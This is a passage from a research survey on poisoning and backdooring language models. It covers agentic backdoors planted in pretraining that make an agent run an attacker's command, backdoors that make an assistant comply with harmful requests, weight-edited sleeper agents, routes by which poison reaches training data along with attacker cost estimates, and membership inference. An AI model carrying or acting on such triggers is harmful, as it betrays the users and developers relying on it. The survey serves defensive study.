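*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests whether a backdoor planted in pretraining persists when the model is later trained as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. Clean post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of command-line and general tasks, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

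The experiments compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were made-up conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command. Declarations stated as technical fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the command. The experiments also compared rare strings as triggers with triggers made of ordinary text that a user of the targeted system might type anyway.

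The agent produced 32 answers to each test prompt. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one answer contained the command. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained it, which is the chance of success in a single try. The table gives Pass@32 for declarations, with Pass@1 in brackets, both averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
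|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
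| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |

Pass@32 measures the risk from an attacker who gets 32 tries and needs only one success. It can be far higher than the risk in a single encounter. With the ordinary trigger, the final 4-billion-parameter agent had a pass@32 of 93% but ran the command in only about half of its answers. With the rare string, the successes were concentrated in a few prompts. If every answer had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

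The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply during clean fine-tuning because the pretrained models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught them to answer requests with commands, which allowed the planted rule to affect their behaviour. A low ASR straight after pretraining is therefore poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Demonstrations were much less effective. At 4 billion parameters, the final Pass@32 was 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite the habit of responding that demonstrations teach, whereas nothing in the clean data contradicts the supposed fact taught by declarations. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the declarations also came in more styles (50 against 20), which may have helped the model generalise.

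The abstract mentions an ASR of about 92% at a 0.1% poison rate, which comes from the ordinary trigger, and a positive ASR at 0.0005%, which comes from a single run with the rare string. In that run, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a final Pass@32 of 1.4% and a Pass@1 of 0.07%, or roughly 22 successes in 32,000 answers. It never ran the command without the trigger, so the effect is probably real but very weak. All the runs with 250 poisoned documents ended at zero.

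### What preference training switches off

In *Agentic Backdoors*, DPO on safety preferences barely changed the ASR. It had a much larger effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the backdoor made an assistant comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave an ASR of over 90% straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference training, whether by DPO or by reinforcement learning from a reward model, then reduced the ASR to nearly zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the clean data covered the same harmful requests as the backdoor.

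The backdoor worked again when the attacker also poisoned the preference data by swapping the better and worse answers for prompts with the trigger. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean DPO. Swapping 1.5% of the preference pairs, without any earlier poison, gave an ASR of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. (Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they don't represent equal numbers of examples.)

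The two kinds of poison depended on each other even more when training used a reward model. Swapping 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect alone, but when the earlier fine-tuning data was also poisoned, the attack succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest. This fits the difficulty that Rando and Tramèr found, since the earlier poison supplies the harmful answers that a corrupted reward model needs.

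Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments don't fully support this, because the additional poison was in the preference data itself. That poison may have prevented the backdoor from being erased, rather than reviving it afterwards. In a three-stage test on Llama 3 8B, poisoned fine-tuning was followed by clean DPO and then reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not return. A backdoor may therefore be gone if its attack success rate is zero after one clean stage, but a developer still has reason to check the data for the next stage.

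### Slow decay in pretraining

Poison from a web page may enter a model early in pretraining, and the behaviour it plants must then survive training on a lot of clean text. Souly and colleagues tested this with their language-switching backdoor in Pythia. They poisoned the model in three ways, varying the frequency of poisoned batches and the amount of poison in each, until the attack success rate was close to 100%. Then they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.4 billion tokens.

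The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Backdoors that start with equally high ASRs therefore may not last equally long, and the rate of decline over the first few hundred steps doesn't reliably predict which will last longer. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which poisoning method lasts longest.

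This slow decline contrasts with the rapid loss of planted behaviour in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Part of the difference may come from how much the model still has to learn. Further training on clean text produces small gradients in a model that already predicts such text fairly well, while fine-tuning for a new task changes the model more. The behaviours and models also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

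In ordinary pretraining, poison spread throughout the data would keep renewing the backdoor, so its survival would depend mostly on the clean text that follows the last poisoned document. Many developers finish pretraining with a phase of selected high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors* identifies how such a phase affects poison as an open question. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors they planted with 250 documents survive post-training.

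### Conflicting effects of model size

The final ASR in *Agentic Backdoors* rises with model size, which suggests that larger models keep planted behaviour better. Graf and colleagues' experiment with company preferences suggests the opposite. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on the same clean chat and safety data. The table gives the remaining shift towards the favoured company in percentage points relative to an unpoisoned model and, in brackets, as a share of the shift before fine-tuning.

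| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 1.8 (60%) | 5.5 (58%) | 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 3.1 (66%) | 5.3 (33%) | 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 4.2 (65%) | 2.9 (19%) | 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 1.5 (14%) | 2.7 (15%) | 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 (21%) | 3.3 (18%) | 2.6 (14%) |

At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the two largest kept less than 15%. At lower rates, the largest model kept around a fifth. Shifts of one to three points could be chance, so the difference between the two largest models means little. The overall decline with model size is more convincing because it also appeared with other poison formats. For text without speaker labels, Graf and colleagues found that the remaining shift fell from 9.0 points in the smallest model to −0.3 in the largest.

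Graf and colleagues compare each model's preference before and after fine-tuning, so their percentages measure retention. The trend in *Agentic Backdoors* is in the final ASR, which depends on both how well a model learned the rule in pretraining and how much of it survived. Larger models could end with a higher ASR because they learned the rule better, even if they lost the same share of it. The test after pretraining can't separate these effects because the models didn't yet know the conversation format. Counting one success in 32 tries as enough doesn't explain the trend, since Pass@1 also rises with model size.

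The clean data may have opposed Graf and colleagues' planted preference more than the behaviour planted in *Agentic Backdoors*. The preference affects answers to ordinary questions about companies, and fine-tuning on chats may teach a model to answer such questions more evenly. The clean data in *Agentic Backdoors* never contradicts the rule about the trigger. If larger models learn more from every example, they should learn both the poison and any opposing lessons better. Size would then help the attacker unless later data contradicts the planted behaviour, in which case it would help the developer.

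Zhang and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Their planted preferences, which included the three pairs of companies that Graf and colleagues later used, survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no clear effect. But they used different post-training data and a different mixture of comparisons in the poison.

The two studies also differed in how much data they trained on. In the main experiment of *Agentic Backdoors*, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest at any given poisoning rate, which makes its low retention more striking. When *Agentic Backdoors* used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger and trained larger models on more clean text, the final Pass@32 was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters,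 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and together they don't show a steady rise with model size.

Other experiments don't settle how model size affects persistence. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though they had planted them after pretraining. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was highest at 7 billion parameters and about equally low at 3 and 30 billion. However, the 30-billion-parameter agent belonged to a newer model family, and it was not typical of large models because planting the backdoor had cut the number of coding tasks it could solve from 101 of 300 to 20.

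## How poisoned content reaches training sets

In most experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned content directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it there, either by publishing it where a developer's software will collect it or by supplying data or models that developers use.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Much pretraining text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save the pages they find. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, supplies about 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl pages and Dolma 3's filters to trace what happens to a comment added to a web page.

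The crawler saves each page's code without running its scripts. An extraction program then discards menus and other surrounding material and keeps the plain text. Simple rules remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short or too long, or contain too much repetition or too many symbols. One classifier drops pages that don't seem to be in English, and another scores their quality. Deduplication removes extra copies of pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining text in cleaner prose.

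Outsiders have the most influence before the crawl. Site owners decide what their pages contain and whether to allow crawlers, and many sites let visitors add comments or edit the text. After the crawl, outsiders can only hope that their text survives filtering and deduplication. Open projects publish their filters, so anyone can test a text on them, but this seems to help little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise poisoned comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly, probably because the filters score whole pages and a short comment hardly changes a page's score. Deduplication made no difference to survival either, presumably because it also compares whole pages.

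### Links and snapshots

Attackers can poison large datasets much more easily by exploiting two weaknesses in how people share them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) called these attacks split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

Split-view poisoning affects datasets that consist of links. The publishers of LAION-400M, for example, released 400 million captions with links to the matching pictures, because storing and sharing the pictures raises problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Everyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures, perhaps years later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses, which the dataset still pairs with the original captions.

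Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year at 2023 prices. To test whether this would be enough, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen target picture in 60% of cases, although the attacker could not write the captions. They also bought some of the expired domains and counted requests for the missing pictures, without serving any poisoned ones. They found that more than 800 downloads of the datasets would have been open to attack.

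Frontrunning affects datasets made from snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false statement that is online when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time an edit to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits, and their estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast one user can edit, so they consider such high rates unlikely in practice. Wikipedia's share of training data has also shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train the 2018 language model BERT, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

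The publishers of six datasets responded to the split-view attack by adding cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each picture. If a picture has changed in any way, its code no longer matches and the downloader can discard the picture. This stops the attack completely but also removes many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original codes, since websites often resize or compress images. Hashes also cannot help if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher first saw it. Three datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper still had no hashes.

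For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include editors' corrections. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, still describes securing web-scale datasets as future work.

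### How many comments would survive

An attacker without a domain or a snapshot to exploit could leave comments on ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that such a comment ends up in a training corpus with a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with poisoned ones, and 71.9% of these were still there after text extraction. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters. The result is

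0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get n poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker therefore has to try to poison about n/0.0013 pages. That is about 190,000 pages for the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The table starts from the more exact figure of 186,000 and shows where pages drop out.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
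| Pages the attacker tries | – | 186,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,320 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,550 |
| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts fail because the page has no comments, so the attacker would place only about 6,300. However, only 23% of the pages with comments in a larger sample accepted them from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need about 820,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, but the estimate can't account for this because Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real sites. They also tested only one set of data filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

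The figure of 250 documents doesn't easily apply to comments either. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text, and nobody has shown that this would be enough.

Planting a preference would take far more poisoned text. The lowest poison rate in Graf and colleagues' training experiments was 0.001% of tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, or about two million surviving comments. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try to place comments on about 1.5 billion pages. An attacker could focus on a less common language, which has less clean text, and Graf and colleagues consider developers of non-English models especially vulnerable.

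Anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites through advertising, which looks like a more convenient route, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. 93% of the slots contained only an empty placeholder, because a script fetches the advertisement when a visitor opens the page and the crawler doesn't run scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose text the extraction program can't read. None of the readable text came from advertisers. The result applies to automated advertising, not to sponsored articles, which are part of the page itself.

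Whether poison survives rewriting depends on its type. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia after the pages had passed all the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, while gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2%. When the poison was a harmful answer to a request containing a trigger, the answer survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Paraphrasing is supposed to keep a text's meaning, so it tends to preserve false claims and remove meaningless strings.

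If a gibberish document has a 1.2% chance of surviving the rewrite, an attacker would have to try about 15 million pages to get 250 such documents into the corpus. This assumes that the developer trains only on the rewritten text. If the original pages also stay in the corpus, rewriting offers much less protection.

### Data and models from other people

Fewer people contribute to post-training data than to web text. Contractors write example answers and compare pairs of answers, and some companies also train on conversations with users. Contractors and users can influence the data directly, but each normally supplies only a small part of it. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, dishonest raters had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons to get a backdoor into the finished assistant. One person in a large workforce would struggle to corrupt that many.

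Someone who publishes a whole dataset doesn't face this limit, because other developers may download it and train on all of it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Many developers start from a published checkpoint because training a model from scratch is expensive, and they inherit whatever its publisher put into it.

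The publisher of a checkpoint can also tamper with the model without poisoned data, by editing its weights. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a backdoor. Leading AI agents were able to detect such edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in practice. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but a developer who builds on the checkpoint faces much the same problem.

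Altered checkpoints are common, and most have nothing to do with backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Finding that such a model's parameters differ from the original's doesn't reveal whether the uploader also added a backdoor, because abliteration itself changes the parameters.

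An intruder or a dishonest employee could also alter a company's data from the inside. Banerjee points out that this may leave no obvious traces in the finished model. Attackers can also compromise an AI agent without interfering with training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists software packages and prompt templates alongside datasets and checkpoints. Tampering with a prompt template makes the agent misbehave without changing its model, and restoring the template solves the problem.

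### Campaigns and what they have changed

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, openly tries to poison AI systems by asking website owners to feed crawlers computer code that contains errors. Its members write on their website that machine intelligence is a threat to humanity and that they want to damage it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, cites an anonymous source who told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. It isn't known how many websites take part or whether developers filter the code out. They would probably need to supply a great deal of faulty code to make a noticeable difference, because the project aims for general damage, which clean data dilutes, and programmers already publish plenty of such code by accident.

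Other groups plant specific falsehoods. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that gained 46,000 followers in about seven months. In June 2026 its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries repeated the claim. Reddit took no action against the group because it regards the posts as obvious satire. A media researcher interviewed by AdNews compared the group's methods to those of companies that write web pages to get AI systems to mention their brands.

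DuckDuckGo's language model almost certainly didn't train on the hoax, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. Gizmodo's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) says that DuckDuckGo uses ready-made models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Gizmodo reported the false answer on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which left very little time for one of those companies to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. A search tool can find a new page and pass it to an existing model within seconds.

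A journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents this as training-data poisoning, but 24 hours is far too short for the chatbots to have learned the ranking through training.

State-linked propaganda is harder to assess because it runs for years, long enough to affect both search results and training data. The pro-Russian Pravda network publishes millions of articles on websites with few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it writes mainly for AI systems. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network and that several linked to its articles. The links suggest that these chatbots found the articles through search, but training on earlier articles may also have made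 the models more likely to repeat the claims.

To separate the two explanations, a tester can switch off the chatbot's web access and ask again. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. If the model still makes it, the tester can ask an older version that finished training before the claim was first published. A difference between the versions would point to training, though it wouldn't show who wrote the text or why. None of the reports on the Reddit hoax, the hot-dog ranking or Poison Fountain includes such a test.

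Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different pictures. In the smaller dataset, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They also found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a sample of the millions of domains there whose pictures had changed. The downloads they checked dated from 2022 or earlier, before most of the campaigns described here began.

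## What membership inference and poisoning have in common

Data poisoning works because a few training examples can change what a model does. The same influence can reveal what a model was trained on, since models often behave slightly differently on their training examples. Membership inference uses this difference to decide whether a given example was in the training set. A patient could use it to find out whether a hospital's model was trained on their records, and a novelist could use it to check whether a chatbot was trained on their book.

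### The membership game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on randomly drawn data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester one of the training examples or a new example from the same source. The tester may query the model and has to say whether the example was in the training data.

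Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest membership inference test labels an example a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. Carlini and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It should have been most reliable for the images with the lowest loss, but only 48% of the lowest 1% were members. Many images are so easy that a model classifies them confidently without having trained on them.

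Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure. Suppose one test identifies 0.1% of the people in a medical dataset with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are right 50.05% of the time, but only the first exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues instead report the true-positive rate, the share of members that the test identifies, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold had a true-positive rate of 0%.

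### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

A fixed threshold ignores how difficult each example is. To correct for this, the tester trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the example in question and half without. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) takes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label and converts it into a score, φ = log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve. The tester fits one curve to the models trained with the example (mean μ₁, standard deviation σ₁) and another to the models trained without it (μ₀, σ₀), then computes

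Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²),

where φ is now the score of the model under test and N is the height of each curve at that score. The tester guesses "member" if Λ is above a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

In a made-up example with two photographs, both curves have a standard deviation of 1 for each photograph. The first shows a boat from an odd angle. Shadow models score 4 on average if they trained on it and −1 if they didn't. The model under test scores 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, so Λ is about 1,800. The second photograph is easy to classify, and the averages are 6.2 and 6.0. The model scores 7, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%, but Λ is only 1.2. A loss threshold would pick the easy photograph as the more likely member, although the evidence of membership is strong only for the boat photograph.

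With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of this improvement, since it rose only from 59.4% for the loss threshold to 63.8% for LiRA. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates for testers who see only a model's outputs. LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of the model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, so a developer can roughly estimate the risk without running the attack.

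### Memorisation and influence

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation through the same comparison between training with and without an example. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a training set D, it is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D gives yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on D without i gives yᵢ for xᵢ].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If a model gives a mislabelled photograph its wrong label 95% of the time after training on it and 2% of the time otherwise, the memorisation score is 0.93. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, applied the same idea to the influence of example i on a different input x′ with the correct label y′:

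infl(i, x′) = Pr[a model trained on D gives y′ for x′] − Pr[a model trained on D without i gives y′ for x′].

Memorisation is thus an example's influence on itself. (The influence functions used in targeted attacks estimate similar effects from gradients, without retraining.)

An attacker using membership inference looks for a training example's effect on the model's behaviour, usually on that same example. A poisoner wants to change the model's behaviour on other inputs, such as a chosen photograph or every input with a trigger, and usually combines the effects of several examples. Both attacks depend on examples that change the model, but an example that is useful for one attack may not be useful for the other.

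In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, few memorised training images had a large effect on accuracy on any one test image. They trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and compared the networks that had trained on each image with those that hadn't. The networks memorised 18,099 of the images, with memorisation scores of at least 0.25, but Feldman and Zhang found only 1,015 pairs in which a memorised image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. So at most 6% of the memorised images had an effect that large on any of the 10,000 test images. In ImageNet, about 32% of more than a million images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and they found 1,641 such pairs.

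A blurred photograph with a random wrong label could be easy to identify as training data but useless as poison. The network has to memorise the label, but if no other input resembles the photograph, little else changes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, likewise notes that models probably memorise all very unusual examples, but that some of these have little effect on any test example.

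Feldman and Zhang looked only for helpful effects within a class, so these counts don't measure how many images could serve as poison. A poisoner wants a harmful effect and can design an example for one target. The strongest pairs they found were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which fits the observation that mislabelled copies of the target make effective poison.

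Poison can also work when each example is hard to detect. In gradient matching, 500 slightly altered images push the network in the same direction, so no single image needs a large effect.

Developers can't simply prevent memorisation, because it can also make models more accurate. Feldman argues that rare kinds of input may appear only once in the training data, and a model can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both to do well on rare inputs. When Feldman and Zhang removed the CIFAR-100 training images that had a large influence on accuracy for individual test images, overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%.

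### Differential privacy limits both

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on the effect of every possible example. Let p(S | D) be the probability that training on D produces a model in some set S. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

p(S | D) ≤ e^ε p(S | D′) + δ

for every set S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ is zero, researchers call this pure differential privacy.

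The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent that *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes step by step. The developer limits the length of each example's gradient to a fixed value C, a step called clipping, then adds random noise in proportion to C before updating the parameters. Clipping caps what one example can contribute, and the noise hides contributions of that size. DP-SGD makes each pass through the data take 10 to 30 times as long and often lowers accuracy sharply. The best ImageNet accuracy the paper lists for training from scratch is 39.2%, at ε = 8.

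The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let D contain the example in question, let D′ be the same data without it, and let S be the set of models for which the tester would guess "member". Then p(S | D) is the true-positive rate and p(S | D′) is the false-positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. LiRA identified 8.4% of members at that false positive rate on CIFAR-10, which would be possible only if ε were at least ln(8.4/0.1), or about 4.4.

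Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a similar limit for poisoning. Let the attacker's loss A be zero or more, and let J(D) be its average over training runs on D. Suppose that D̃ differs from D in one poisoned example. For any number a, the models with A > a form a set, so under pure differential privacy

Pr[A > a | D] ≤ e^ε Pr[A > a | D̃].

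The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral of Pr[A > a] over all a from zero upwards. Integrating both sides therefore gives J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D̃). If the attacker changes k examples, one can apply this step k times, which gives

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D).

With ε = 1, one poisoned example can't reduce the attacker's expected loss below 37% of its original value. With ten, the limit falls to 0.0045%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The limit on membership inference stays useful at the same ε because it concerns only one example. Keeping the 37% limit for 250 poisoned documents would require ε = 0.004.

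A second form of Ma and colleagues' theorem is useful for attacks that either succeed or fail. It shows that k poisoned examples can multiply the probability of success by at most e^(kε). If one clean training run in a million produced the target behaviour, ten poisoned examples at ε = 1 could raise the chance to at most 2.2%. With fourteen, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. The guarantees are weaker still if δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD, because enough poisoned examples might then reduce the attacker's expected loss to zero.

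These limits hold against the best possible attack, and real attacks may be much weaker. Ma and colleagues successfully attacked differentially private models when they could poison enough examples, but their attacks were weaker than the theorem allows. Either better attacks exist or differential privacy protects models better than the theorem guarantees.

### Auditing privacy with poison

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning to investigate this gap. If k poisoned examples change the trained models more than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger. Let p be the share of models trained with the poison that a test flags as poisoned, and q the share of models trained without it that the test flags. Pure differential privacy requires p ≤ e^(kε) q, so

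ε ≥ ln(p/q) / k.

They trained 500 models of each kind and used cautious estimates of p and q, so that the chance of overstating ε was at most 1%. With so few models, even a perfect test can't show that ε is above 4.54.

An auditor can also estimate ε with membership inference on ordinary examples. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible example, so the auditor can design one with an unusually large effect. Ordinary backdoor poison did badly in these audits because it relies on large gradients, which clipping shortens. Jagielski and colleagues instead chose poison that shifts the model in a direction in which the clean data vary little, so that even a small shift is detectable. For a small network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, their poison gave a lower bound of 0.46 on ε, while membership inference gave only 0.04.

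Later audits came closer to the proven values. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) extended the method to logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers and random forests, designing the poisoned example differently for each. They also found possible privacy violations in existing software.

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues then nearly matched the proven ε on ordinary datasets, provided the auditor sees every update during training. Because DP-SGD adds noise with a known bell-curve shape, they could estimate the probability of rare outcomes from common ones, which cut the number of training runs needed from thousands to two. Their audits caught programming errors that earlier audits had missed.

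The gap in the earlier audit therefore probably came more from the auditor's limited access than from a proof that overestimated the possible leakage. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less than the proven ε allows. An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove it, since a stronger attack may exist.

### Weak membership signals in language models

Training hundreds of shadow models takes far too much compute for a leading language model, so most researchers have tried lighter tests based on the model's own token probabilities. They often report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, for which guessing gives 0.5. Some reported values of about 0.8. But Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that those studies took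 their non-members from text published after the model's training data ended, so the tests may only have detected which text was newer.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing text a Pythia model had already been trained on with text from the same dataset that it was trained on only later. No test had an AUC significantly above 0.5 for any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

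Hayes and colleagues asked whether the models left no signal or the tests were too weak to detect it. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each attack. When the models trained once on a standard amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, so there was a modest signal. Repetition strengthened the signal, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass through the data to 0.80 after the tenth.

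Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model's developer had already released a version trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions. Outside testers would almost never have such a close comparison.

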